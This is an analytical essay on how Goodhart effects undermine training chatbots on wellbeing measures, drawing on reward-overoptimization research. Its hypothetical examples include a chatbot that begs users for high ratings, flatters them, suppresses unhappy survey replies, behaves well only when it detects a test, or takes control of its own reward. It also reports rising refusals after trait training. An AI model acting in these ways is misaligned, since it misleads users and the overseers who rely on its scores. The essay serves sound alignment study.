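# How wellbeing objectives for chatbots fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects

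## Wellbeing measures, optimization pressure and the four Goodhart failures

Developers first train a chatbot's language model to predict text, then train it further so that its replies score well on some signal, usually a record of which replies people prefer. The choice of signal matters more as people talk to chatbots about their relationships, hard decisions and low moods, because in these conversations the reply a person likes best may do them little good. OpenAI's *Optimizing ChatGPT* describes how the company withdrew an update that had made its model too agreeable, and has since been trying to measure whether answers are useful over the long term as well as whether people liked them in the moment.

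In this debate, wellbeing means how well a person's life goes over weeks and longer, which can differ a lot from how they feel about one reply. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that providers should offer a mode that trains for wellbeing. They illustrate this difference with an athlete who feels both discomfort and pride in the gym, and a smoker who enjoys a cigarette while disdaining the habit. Nobody can record wellbeing directly, so a developer has to record something it believes indicates wellbeing (a wellbeing measure) and reward the chatbot for raising it. The reward turns the measure into a wellbeing objective. In formulas, G stands for wellbeing and M for the measure.

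The trouble with such substitutes is known as Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that when policymakers put pressure on a statistical regularity in order to control something, the regularity usually collapses. For a chatbot, the regularity might be that people who rate their chats highly also tend to be doing well, and the pressure is training. Most people know the law in a later paraphrase, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark that people use the term so broadly that its meaning is no longer clear. They distinguish four mechanisms, which Garrabrant had first set out in a forum post in December 2017.

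### Five measures for one imaginary provider

Picture a provider with a few million users that wants its chatbot to do them good. It has five measures to choose from.

The easiest measure to collect is a positive reaction to a single reply, such as a heart or a thumbs-up. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on the heart emoji that people can attach to its assistant's messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a model to predict, from up to ten turns of conversation, how likely a reply was to get one. This prediction became one part of the reward, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. The researchers chose the heart partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active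 in their second week. This is evidence about retention, but it doesn't show how well those users were doing.

The provider could instead record mood at the end of a chat. Many real people will skip a prompt asking how they feel, and some researchers use a simulated user instead, a language model that plays a person and reports a mood. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Chinese company Tencent, gave this model a persona, a background, an aim for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the model reasoned about how the reply had made its character feel and adjusted a score between 0 and 100. The final score, divided by 100, was the reward. Training on 500 such scenarios raised a small open model's score from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark built from the same kind of simulated user. *EIBench* (2026) treats relief and a better relationship as different things,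 so it scores both how upset the simulated person is and how willing they are to trust the chatbot. The reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

A provider can also use a model judge. It writes a rubric, which is a list of what a good reply should do, and a second language model grades each reply against it. OpenAI already scores its models automatically for something close to wellbeing. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, the score for handling emotional reliance rises from 0.507 for an August 2025 version to 0.976 for an October version. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes checking replies against written taxonomies of desired behavior, using both automated grading and independent clinicians. OpenAI presents these scores as tests, but such a test could be used as a training reward with very little work. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream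 Utility* (2026) studies judges used in training and in selecting replies. It reports that finer-grained ratings often improved the training outcome without consistently making the judge more accurate, so a judge's usefulness for training needs to be assessed separately from its accuracy.

A survey some weeks later comes closest to measuring wellbeing as defined above. Anderson and colleagues propose letting users opt in to follow-ups after days or weeks, with questions about regret or progress toward goals, and they point to established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They would use the answers for evaluation first and for training only after validation. Training on the answers is difficult because one answer may have to cover dozens of conversations, and the provider can't tell from it which reply helped. They suggest a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome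 from part of a conversation, so that training can use the prediction long before the survey comes back.

Last, the provider could read usage patterns as signs of reliance. Anderson and colleagues list repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress, disrupted sleep or work, and dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions. They propose that the chatbot respond to these signs by slowing down, naming the pattern or suggesting outside help. A provider could also subtract the number of signs from the reward, so that a high M would mean few signs of reliance.

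### From a measure to optimization pressure

Training requires a score for every reply the model tries, possibly millions of them. A model judge or a simulated user can score that many replies, but people can't. For hearts, surveys and usage patterns, which come from people, the provider therefore trains a reward model to predict the measure and uses its predictions as the reward. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the standard reason for using a reward model, which is that a person needs time and care to answer the real question ("how helpful is this response?").

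M can differ from G, and the reward model adds a second gap because its prediction can differ from M. Most of the careful experiments cover only the gap between the prediction and M. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels, so they could always look up the supposedly true score. They state that their design does not cover any mismatch between raters' labels and what people actually want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a similar design with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. For the imaginary provider, the gold score corresponds to the hearts users would really give or the surveys they would really fill in, not to their wellbeing, so these results probably understate how far a wellbeing objective can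 go wrong.

Either gap matters only when it changes how outputs are ranked. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls a reward misspecified when the proxy fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of outputs. A mood score does harm in training if it ranks flattery above a useful warning, but not if it is ten points too high for everyone.

Optimization pressure is how hard training selects for a high score. Its simplest form is best-of-n: the model drafts n replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Han and colleagues used n = 4, and repeatedly updated their model on the winning replies. The usual yardstick for pressure is the KL divergence, a number for how far the trained model's replies have moved from those of the base model, meaning the chatbot as it was before this training:

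KL = average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), over replies y drawn from the trained model

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives reply y, and π₀(y) is the same probability for the base model. Identical models have a KL divergence of zero. If training does nothing except restrict the model to replies that scored in the base model's top 1 percent, each remaining reply becomes a hundred times as likely, and the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

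For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the base model is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, rank all the base model's replies by score and let u be a reply's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The base model's replies are spread evenly over u, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1)·log u under that density, and since log u averages −1/n, the formula follows. It gives 0.6 nats for best-of-4, 3.2 for best-of-64, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10 for best-of-60,000.

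So best-of-n can hardly apply more than mild pressure, because its replies stay close to what the base model writes and each further nat of distance requires nearly three times as many drafts. Strong pressure, which moves replies far from the base model, normally comes from reinforcement learning, where the developer adjusts the model step by step toward higher reward. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

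Developers often limit the divergence with a penalty or a fixed budget. The right budget depends on the reward model's training data. Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. By that formula, doubling the data raises the useful budget by only about 0.7 nats.

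KL divergence has known weaknesses as a measure of optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so values from the two methods can't readily be compared. They also point out that a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL. Suppose the base model ends one chat in twenty by urging the user to come back tomorrow. A trained model that does so every time, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3 nats, from the base model. That is less than the divergence for best-of-64, but a user would notice the change immediately.

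### The four failures

*New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant worked, illustrates all four mechanisms with basketball. In the regressional case, height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably not be as good as the best player, who was 6'3". In the extremal case, the tallest man on record, at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. In the causal case, someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people play well and takes up basketball, but practicing doesn't make him taller. In the adversarial case, an aspiring player can lie about his height.

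In Manheim and Garrabrant's formal setting, a regulator cares about a goal G, can observe only a metric M, and selects the states of the world in which M reaches some threshold. The imaginary provider is such a regulator, and each state is a conversation together with what happens to the user afterwards.

Regressional failure comes from noise. In the simple model, M = G + noise. A conversation with a very high M probably has a high G and probably also a positive error, so its G will tend to fall short of its M. If the provider keeps the replies that received the most hearts, it keeps good replies along with some that happened to reach people in a generous mood. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable for any inexact measure, though in their model the selected states still have a higher G than the average state.

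In extremal failure, optimization moves replies into a range where the link between the measure and wellbeing no longer holds. The paper gives two versions. In the first, the link is an approximation fitted to ordinary cases, and the terms it leaves out grow large in unusual ones. In the second, the true relationship between the measure M and the goal G changes at a threshold a, so that G = M + x when M is at most a and G = M + y above it, where y may be far below x. For example, an instrument may misread wind speeds above its design limit. The provider might check its rubric on ordinary replies, find that warmer ones helped people more, and then train until the replies are warmer than any it had checked.

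Causal failure occurs when training raises something correlated with wellbeing without affecting wellbeing. In the simple model, the goal G causes the measure M, or a third factor causes both. Raising M by a route that bypasses G then leaves G unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three such causal structures. Suppose that people whose lives improve ask the chatbot for reassurance less often. The provider could reduce those requests by making the chatbot curt, but its users would take the same worries somewhere else.

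Adversarial failure involves an agent with its own goal. The measure M equals G + X, where G is wellbeing and X is everything else in the measure. An agent that knows the provider will select on M can favor states in which both X and its own goal are high. When the provider selects for high M, it then gets high X and the agent's goal too. Manheim and Garrabrant link this version to Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that people corrupt the indicators that others use to judge them. In another version, the regulator creates the problem by rewarding people for raising the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story in which the British in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A provider faces adversarial failure when its chatbot raises end-of-chat mood scores by telling users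 that a low rating would hurt it.

Regressional and extremal failure require only selection, so a provider could run into both just by picking the best conversations from an old log. Causal failure requires someone to intervene to move the measure, and adversarial failure requires a second agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a rough order in which the failures appear as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. It offers no measurements to support this order, which may differ between a heart and a survey.

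### Where causal failure ends and adversarial failure begins

In human institutions, it is usually clear who is the regulator and who is the agent. In a footnote to their paper, Manheim and Garrabrant note that a teacher who alters grades commits a causal failure if the teacher set the goal, and an adversarial one if a school authority did. The distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the provider sets the reward and the model acts. In the paper's formula for a cobra effect, the agent's new goal equals its old goal plus the regulator's measure, which is almost a literal description of training a model on M. By the paper's terms, then, many of a trained chatbot's causal failures are also cobra effects. The paper also includes a "non-causal" cobra effect, in which pressure from the agent causes extremal failure or worsens regressional failure, so the adversarial category,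 strictly applied, would include nearly every failure.

Later writers define adversarial failure more narrowly. Gao and colleagues limit it to cases where the model actively manipulates the proxy, and they judged their 2022 models too weak to do this. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reads the taxonomy as separating benign drift from optimization that targets the gap between measure and goal. To apply this intuitive distinction, a provider would have to know what its model is optimizing for. In the hardest case, an AI system takes control of its own reward signal, or changes what people want so that they are easier to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether this is extremal failure, causal failure or some fifth kind.

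A more practical rule is to classify a failure as adversarial when the gain in score comes from influencing the rater or the record. A provider can collect the evidence this requires without deciding whether the model has goals.

The rule needs one refinement, because with most wellbeing measures users rate their own wellbeing, and every reply influences them somehow. The rule should count only influence on how users report their condition, with the condition itself held fixed. If a chatbot consoles a user and the user then reports a better mood, nothing has failed. If it flatters the user, the good mood is real and the measure records it correctly. But if the user's life is no better for it, the failure is causal, or extremal if mood and wellbeing went together until the flattery reached this level. If the chatbot pleads for a high rating, the user gives a higher number for the same mood,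 and the failure is adversarial.

Failures of the other measures can be classified in much the same way. A chatbot influences the rater when its reply tells the model judge that the rubric is satisfied, or when it lowers what the user expects of life just before the survey arrives. It distorts the record when it discourages unhappy users from answering the survey, or gets people to keep one chat open indefinitely so that a counter of separate sessions stays low. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test fits the rule less neatly, since it tampers with neither rater nor record. But it controls which part of its conduct enters the record, which seems enough to count it as adversarial.

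### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum essay, argues that regressional failure is hardly Goodhart's law. If height and basketball ability correlate imperfectly and nothing else goes wrong, seven-footers are still better at basketball on average than people slightly shorter. Height was a decent but imperfect measure before anybody selected on it, and it is no worse afterwards, so no regularity has collapsed. It is unsurprising that people who cannot measure a thing perfectly will not optimize it perfectly. The essay would reserve the law for failures beyond this irreducible error, though it acknowledges that the size of the error can surprise people even when the correlation is high.

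This is probably right as a point about Goodhart's sentence. The case for keeping the category is that one cannot identify failures "over and above" the ordinary error without first knowing how large that error should be. Gao and colleagues used regressional error as that baseline. If well-behaved noise were the only problem, the gold score would have to keep rising with the proxy score. In their experiments it rose and then fell. They concluded that either the noise was less well behaved than assumed or another mechanism was at work, and they attributed the fall mainly to extremal failure. The two failures also need different remedies. By their analysis, periodically retraining the reward model on fresh feedback reduces the losses they assign to extremal failure but not the regressional losses. A provider that treated the two as one problem could spend heavily on new ratings and reduce only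 the extremal losses.

The same essay objects that "adversarial" is too broad, and that the taxonomy mixes two kinds of definition, since this category is defined by agents and the others by statistics or causes. But it accepts the mixture as the best anyone can realistically do, and it would keep the category but subdivide it. One subdivision is corrupted information, where the agent finds it easier to deceive whoever is checking than to achieve the goal. In a reply, Manheim agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and pointed to his later work, which argues that every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, we should expect the categories to overlap, because "adversarial" describes who causes a failure and the other names describe how it happens.

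The narrower rule about raters and records answers much of the complaint about breadth, because it keeps roughly the part that the essay calls corrupted information. That part deserves its own name because it undermines the remedies for noise and extremal failure. A provider can counter noise by collecting more ratings, and extremal failure by collecting ratings on the new kinds of replies. Both remedies assume that the ratings are honest evidence, which no longer holds when a model can sway the raters.

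Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* offers an alternative scheme, which sorts the causes of Goodhart problems by the three features in its title. The fourfold division is still in common use, though, and Manheim and Garrabrant never claimed that its categories were mutually exclusive. They expected the failures to occur together often. A single run of training on hearts could reward lucky replies (regressional), push the chatbot into a tone that nobody had tested (extremal), teach it to add cheerful farewells that help no one (causal), and eventually lead it to ask users for hearts (adversarial).

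## Three views on training chatbots with wellbeing measures

The four failures can affect any measure that a provider trains on, including the approval ratings most providers already use. Some people who accept this would still train chatbots on wellbeing measures, because they think approval is a worse substitute for wellbeing. Others would collect the same measures but keep them out of the reward so that they remain informative about wellbeing. A middle position is to include wellbeing measures in the reward, but limit how strongly training optimizes for them and add other objectives to constrain them.

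### Train for wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues begin with the limits of training a model on approval. A rater picks the better of two replies on the spot, so the model learns only from what is visible at that moment. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Raters always prefer the comforting reply, that the other person is probably just busy, and there may be nothing wrong with it on any one evening. Over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the relationship, and comparing single replies will never reveal that harm. Business incentives add to the problem, since retention targets reward continued use even when a person would be better off with less.

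They also cite evidence that the present arrangement isn't serving people well. Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily follow a model's personal advice, but their wellbeing doesn't improve. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic models, which agree with users without good reason, make people more dependent and less inclined to act well toward others.

All this makes a good case that approval is a poor proxy for wellbeing, but it doesn't settle how a replacement would behave in training. A survey could track wellbeing better than hearts do in an old log of conversations, yet stop tracking it sooner once a model optimizes for the survey score. Anderson and colleagues' proposal is fairly modest, though. They would keep approval as the objective for coding or summarizing, and ask providers for at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at long-term outcomes.

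Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of signal for training such a mode. The easiest to collect is a set of behavioral markers that a grader can score on a single reply. The grader checks whether the reply helps the user live with ambiguity instead of resolving it too early, invites the user to take another person's perspective, and keeps emotional support separate from agreement. Psychologists link these behaviors to wellbeing, but Anderson and colleagues say researchers would still have to validate them against outcomes that matter.

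A more expensive signal comes from a value model's running prediction of the eventual outcome. Anderson and colleagues point to a technique called potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Let Φ be the value model's prediction at each point in the conversation, and let M be the outcome the user eventually reports. In the simplest version, the chatbot receives M at the end and, after each reply, a bonus equal to the change in Φ. If Φ starts at 40, rises to 55 after one reply and falls to 50 after the next, the bonuses are +15 and −5. When the conversation closes, Φ drops to zero by convention, which adds a final −50. The bonuses sum to −40, which is minus the starting value, and the same cancellation happens in every conversation:

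total reward = M − Φ(start)

The chatbot can't affect Φ(start), because the value model computes it before the first reply, so the strategy that earns the most reward is the same as it would be with M alone. The bonuses only give earlier feedback on which replies helped. Anderson and colleagues note that this assigns credit but doesn't specify what M should be. The guarantee also depends on receiving the real M. If most users never answer the survey and the provider trains on predictions alone, a reply that makes the value model predict too high an M counts as a success.

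The most demanding signal to collect is a comparison of whole conversations, which ranks those that end in less regret or greater clarity higher. The provider doesn't have to work out which reply led to the outcome, but it has to wait for outcomes to accumulate. Anderson and colleagues propose combining such signals in training that treats helpfulness, support, truthfulness, calibrated uncertainty and the user's agency as separate targets, with explicit limits on unjustified agreement, manipulation and the encouragement of escalation.

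Critics object that follow-up surveys are too noisy and too intrusive to train on. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is hard. They reply that developers already optimize for engagement and retention, which may have long-term effects on people's lives that nobody audits, and that a provider could collect minimal data from people who opt in. I think this answers the privacy objection better than the noise objection. Asking for consent and collecting little data address privacy directly, but the problems with optimizing for engagement don't make surveys less noisy. Relying on volunteers also means fewer answers, from people who may differ from other users.

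To address concerns about paternalism, they would let users choose the chatbot's role, see a short reason whenever it pushes back, and overrule it. The chatbot could be a concierge that does what it is asked, a collaborator, or a coach that challenges the user. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. They object to leaving training alone and fixing the product around it, arguing that a coach mode built on a model trained for approval would continually conflict with what the model had learned.

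Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, make a broader version of the case in *Positive Alignment*. They argue that most alignment research teaches models what to avoid, which still allows a lot of behavior that is harmless but does little good. They want human flourishing to be a technical target at every stage, from the choice of training data to evaluation.

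They also explain why this target shouldn't be a single number. Philosophers have identified a good life with pleasure and satisfaction, with getting what one wants, with a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, and with the exercise of virtues. An end-of-chat mood score fits the first account, and a survey about progress toward goals fits the second. Laukkonen and colleagues don't choose among the four. They warn that training toward one proxy, such as happiness or productivity, may distort the flourishing it is meant to serve, since good lives can include struggle, moral conflict and sometimes suffering. For quick feedback, they suggest markers such as changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others, and whether the chatbot helps someone finish a task and learn to do it alone next time.

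Training still has to rank one reply above another, so someone must decide how to weigh autonomy against comfort. Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to make that decision. They also observe that when a model judges replies by conflicting principles, it in effect becomes a moral arbiter whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

### Two training experiments

Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot on mood in the RLVER project described above. They prefer a simulated user to an ordinary reward model because a researcher can read why the simulated user's score changed. They report that the final score correlates strongly with an established questionnaire about the quality of helping relationships. Their best model's score on the emotional-support benchmark rose to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended in failure fell from 76 to 9 percent. The model's score on casual conversation,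 which the training scenarios didn't cover, rose from 37.8 to 62.1. Its mathematics score barely changed.

These gains are hard to interpret because the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user in both training and testing. The chatbot may have become better at comforting people or just at getting high scores from DeepSeek-V3. Two other results suggest that at least part of the gain is specific to the training setup. The same trained model scored 59.6 instead of 79.2 when the researchers made the simulated user more demanding and more reserved. OpenAI's o3 scored only 62.7 on the emotional-support benchmark but 83.0 on chit-chat, where the trained model scored 62.1. The trained model's chit-chat gain is still evidence of some transfer, but simulated users graded that test too.

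Training also increased the chatbot's use of what the researchers call deep empathy more than eightfold and made praise much more common, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues read this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and they note that the little advice the model gave began to improve the simulated user's mood instead of lowering it. This is roughly what they asked for, since their instructions told the model to aim for a better mood or a closer relationship. But a mood score at the end of a chat doesn't measure whether the change is good for a person who has to settle a rent dispute by Friday.

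A stricter rater didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained another model with the demanding simulated user, and it did worse even when tested with that same user, scoring 44.7 against 59.6. They suggest that a strict rater gives a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from. If a provider makes its measure harder to satisfy in order to prevent gaming, the chatbot may learn less.

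In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded a model for good conduct without measuring how users felt. They used a language model to write difficult conversations around traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, each with its own criteria for a good reply. These conversations made up 5 percent of the training data. The new model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers hadn't used in training, including tests of deception, sycophancy and mental-health support.

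In their full paper, Jagadeesh and colleagues report an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. A control shows that the reward produced the effect. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the trait reward led to significant improvement on seven.

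Some of the improvement seems to come from greater caution. On a test of unhealthy emotional reliance, the score rose from 0.825 to a perfect 1.000, and refusals on such tests rose by 33 percentage points. In ordinary conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. Refusals can't explain all of the improvement, because the trait-trained model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases that neither model refused. On the evaluations built from real usage data, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points. This is decent evidence that rewarding good conduct produces more of it, including in situations the training didn't cover. But the evaluations only scored replies, and nobody checked whether users who received the better replies were doing better a month later.

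### Measure wellbeing, but keep it out of the reward

Someone can think wellbeing measures are quite accurate and still not want to train chatbots on them. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives a classroom example of Campbell's law. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that the number of questions will count toward the grade. Students then ask questions that get in the way of learning, and the number of questions is no longer a useful sign of who is learning.

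The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer make the fullest version of this argument, as it applies to governments, in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2008). They think surveys of life satisfaction capture something real, and they signed guidelines calling for national indicators of wellbeing. But they reject the idea that a government should choose its policies to maximize such an indicator.

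Their main reason is that politicians have an incentive to manipulate a number once it becomes a political goal. Politicians care about the population's happiness, but they also care about their own private benefits and their party's ideology, and they need votes. Governments have stopped counting some of the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce, which lowers the unemployment rate. When countries had to keep deficits below 3 percent of national income to join Europe's monetary union, several, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to meet the limit. A government that can't manipulate one indicator can choose another, and happiness research offers many. Citizens also have a reason to misreport how they feel if they know their answers steer policy.

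Parts of Frey and Stutzer's argument apply easily to chatbots. A provider has revenue to protect as well as users to help, and with five measures available it can favor the one that makes its product look best. Their point about citizens applies less well, since one user's answer among millions would hardly change the training. But the chatbot case is worse in one respect, because their government manipulates definitions and accounts, while a chatbot talks directly to the people who fill in the survey, often just before they do so.

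Frey and Stutzer's second objection would apply even if nobody cheated. In *Happiness and Public Choice* (2010), they imagine a government that raises its happiness index by lowering people's material aspirations, or by getting them to take a happiness pill. The goal of maximizing happiness gives no grounds for rejecting either policy, so people have to decide whether to accept them by some other procedure. Frey and Stutzer add that people value having a say in decisions, apart from the results, and that a government that only measures their satisfaction reduces them to "metric stations". The opt-in mode that Anderson and colleagues propose partly meets this objection, because users choose the aim and can change it.

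Frey and Stutzer would publish several indicators and let citizens and politicians argue over them. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude that nobody can trust a national happiness index once it has become a policy goal, and Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, restates the case against maximizing one. The argument is plausible, but the examples of manipulation come from unemployment and budget figures, so we can't infer from them how quickly or how much a wellbeing survey would degrade.

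In 2018 Facebook changed the ranking of posts in its News Feed to favor "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns inaction at Facebook* (2021) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, justified the change partly by research suggesting that content from brands and publishers did less for users' wellbeing. To measure these interactions, the company gave points to likes, comments and even replies to event invitations, and took into account the relationship between the people involved. The company also wanted a quick remedy for declining engagement, according to internal documents described in CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

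The Wall Street Journal (2021) later obtained internal documents about the results. They included a complaint from Jonah Peretti of the publisher BuzzFeed, who blamed the new ranking when articles on self-care and animals struggled to find an audience. According to Political Wire's summary of the reporting, *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021), Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts toward outrage, which drew the comments and reactions that the ranking rewarded. Staff warned that the change was making the platform angrier. Facebook disputed that its ranking was to blame. The News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, quotes a spokesman as saying that divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed.

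These reports don't include a comparison with a Facebook that kept the old ranking, so they can't show how much anger the change caused. The mechanism is more convincing than the size of the effect. A comment was a reasonable sign of closeness between friends until publishers had a reason to provoke comments. Publishers had to notice what worked and then rewrite their posts, whereas reinforcement learning does this search automatically. Supporters of training on wellbeing could fairly reply that Facebook counted interactions and never measured wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues object to that kind of engagement measure.

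A provider that keeps wellbeing measures out of the reward can instead reward conduct that follows written principles. In constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own replies using a list of principles, and further training uses a model's judgment of which replies follow the principles better. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite work by Kundu and colleagues in which even one short principle, to do what is best for humanity, partly generalized beyond a list of specific faults. Anthropic published a constitution of about eighty pages for its Claude models in January 2026. Laukkonen and colleagues say it relies more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions and describes a character for the model that includes honesty, curiosity and care. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* calls OpenAI's trait training fundamentally different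 from this approach, though both reward a model's behavior without needing a user's mood or survey answers.

A provider can train on written principles without believing that wellbeing measures must never enter the reward. The method matters here because it gives the provider something other than those measures to train on. It has its own Goodhart problem, since a model judge's verdict on whether a reply shows care is a proxy for care. It also gives training no information about how users fare, so a mistaken principle could keep producing replies that are graded well but do people no good. The principles therefore need an outside check, such as a follow-up survey that the provider has never trained on. The provider can take a fall in that survey's results seriously as a warning.

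In practice, it is hard to keep the separation complete. If a provider trains ten candidate models on written principles and releases the one whose test users report the best outcomes, it is doing best-of-n selection with n = 10, applied to models instead of replies. By the formula given earlier, this applies 1.4 nats of pressure, which is mild, but engineers add more each time they change the training after a disappointing survey. Even Frey and Stutzer want the number to have some influence, since they hope a published index will push politicians to justify their actions by it.

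### Optimize a little, with counterweights

If a measure that people act on always exerts some pressure, a provider could try to manage that pressure instead of excluding it. Manheim suggests four ways to do this with metrics in general: using several at once, keeping them secret, choosing among them at random, and deciding on them only after the fact. He also recommends that people with conflicting goals look for an acceptable result instead of an optimal one. He has employees and students in mind, and his methods work differently on a model in training.

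Providers can also use several measures when training chatbots. Meta already did this when it trained on hearts, and Anderson and colleagues want several targets with explicit limits. Choosing a measure at random for each batch adds little. If training rewards mood on one batch and predicted survey answers on the next, the model drifts toward replies that do well on the average of the two, much as if the provider had used that average all along. Keeping the measure secret fails too, because a student has to know the grading rule to exploit it, but a model trained by reinforcement learning learns what scores well by trial and error. A measure stays hidden from training only if the provider leaves it out of the reward, which it can do for some measures while training on others. The provider could also choose some checks after training has finished.

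Manheim warns that secrecy undermines trust, and Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode optimizes for. A provider could satisfy both by publishing its reward and keeping only some of the checks private.

The way a provider combines its measures also matters. Suppose a reply would raise the mood score by 20 points and lower the truthfulness score by 10. If the reward is the sum of the two scores, the reply gains 10 points and training favors it. If the provider instead sets a floor and rejects any reply less truthful than the base model's, it rejects this one despite the higher mood score. Anderson and colleagues ask for explicit limits, which are closer to a floor than a sum, and I think they are right. But a floor works only if the truthfulness score is accurate. If one model judge grades both support and truthfulness, and it scores confident warmth as accuracy,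 the floor fails along with the support score it was meant to limit.

Training "a little" could mean keeping a small KL divergence from the base model, giving the wellbeing measure a small weight in the reward, or using a small share of wellbeing data in training. OpenAI's trait conversations were only 5 percent of the data, yet they raised the model's score on held-out trait tests from 0.406 to 0.607. Jagadeesh and colleagues present that share as evidence that a small amount of such data can have a large effect, and don't claim that it limits over-optimization. A provider that wants to stop early can't use the reward to decide when, because the reward normally keeps rising.

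### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as who should decide what a good life is. Much of the rest concerns factual questions about training, which the four types of failure help to separate.

If a high survey score overstates wellbeing by some stable amount, training on the survey improves wellbeing by less than the scores indicate but still does good, and Anderson and colleagues have the stronger argument. If nearly all of the rise in scores is error, a provider would be collecting sensitive data for almost no benefit.

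The middle position depends most on how far replies can move from the base model's before the measure stops tracking wellbeing. It works only if they can move some distance and the provider can tell how far. If the measure stops tracking wellbeing early or without warning, limiting the optimization pressure gives little protection.

Anyone who rewards a behavior in the hope of an outcome needs the behavior to cause that outcome. The markers proposed by Anderson and colleagues, OpenAI's traits and Anthropic's principles all describe how a good adviser behaves. People who get such advice may do better because of it, but those who seek it out and accept it might have done better anyway.

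Frey and Stutzer's argument is strongest on manipulation. Collecting more and fresher ratings doesn't help much if the chatbot can change how people report feeling without changing how they feel. How strictly providers should keep wellbeing measures out of the reward therefore depends on how readily models learn to do this and whether providers would notice.

The remaining question is whether a measure's behavior before training predicts its behavior during training. If it does, Anderson and colleagues' proposal to validate follow-up surveys before training on them is sensible. But validation takes place while no model is optimizing for the measure, and Goodhart's law describes how measures fail once a model is optimizing for them.

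## Regressional failure: how much of a rising score is error

The share of a rising score that is error depends on how the measure's errors are distributed and whether they are related to wellbeing. In the mildest case, wellbeing rises with the score, but by less, so training on the measure still benefits users.

### Normal errors

Write the simple model as M = G + E, where E is the error, and suppose that G and E are independent, average zero and follow normal distributions (bell curves). The measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from wellbeing:

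r = Var(G) / Var(M) = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

To find how much wellbeing to expect at a given score, write G as r·M plus a remainder. The covariance of the remainder with the score is Var(G) − r·Var(M), which is zero by the definition of r. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the remainder averages zero at every score. That leaves

expected G at a given score = r × M

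Gao and colleagues derive the same formula and show that it also holds approximately for errors that stay within narrow bounds, whatever their shape.

Suppose the reliability is 0.5 and G has variance 1. Then M has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Multiplying these averages by 1.41 gives the winning reply's expected score, and half of that is its expected wellbeing.

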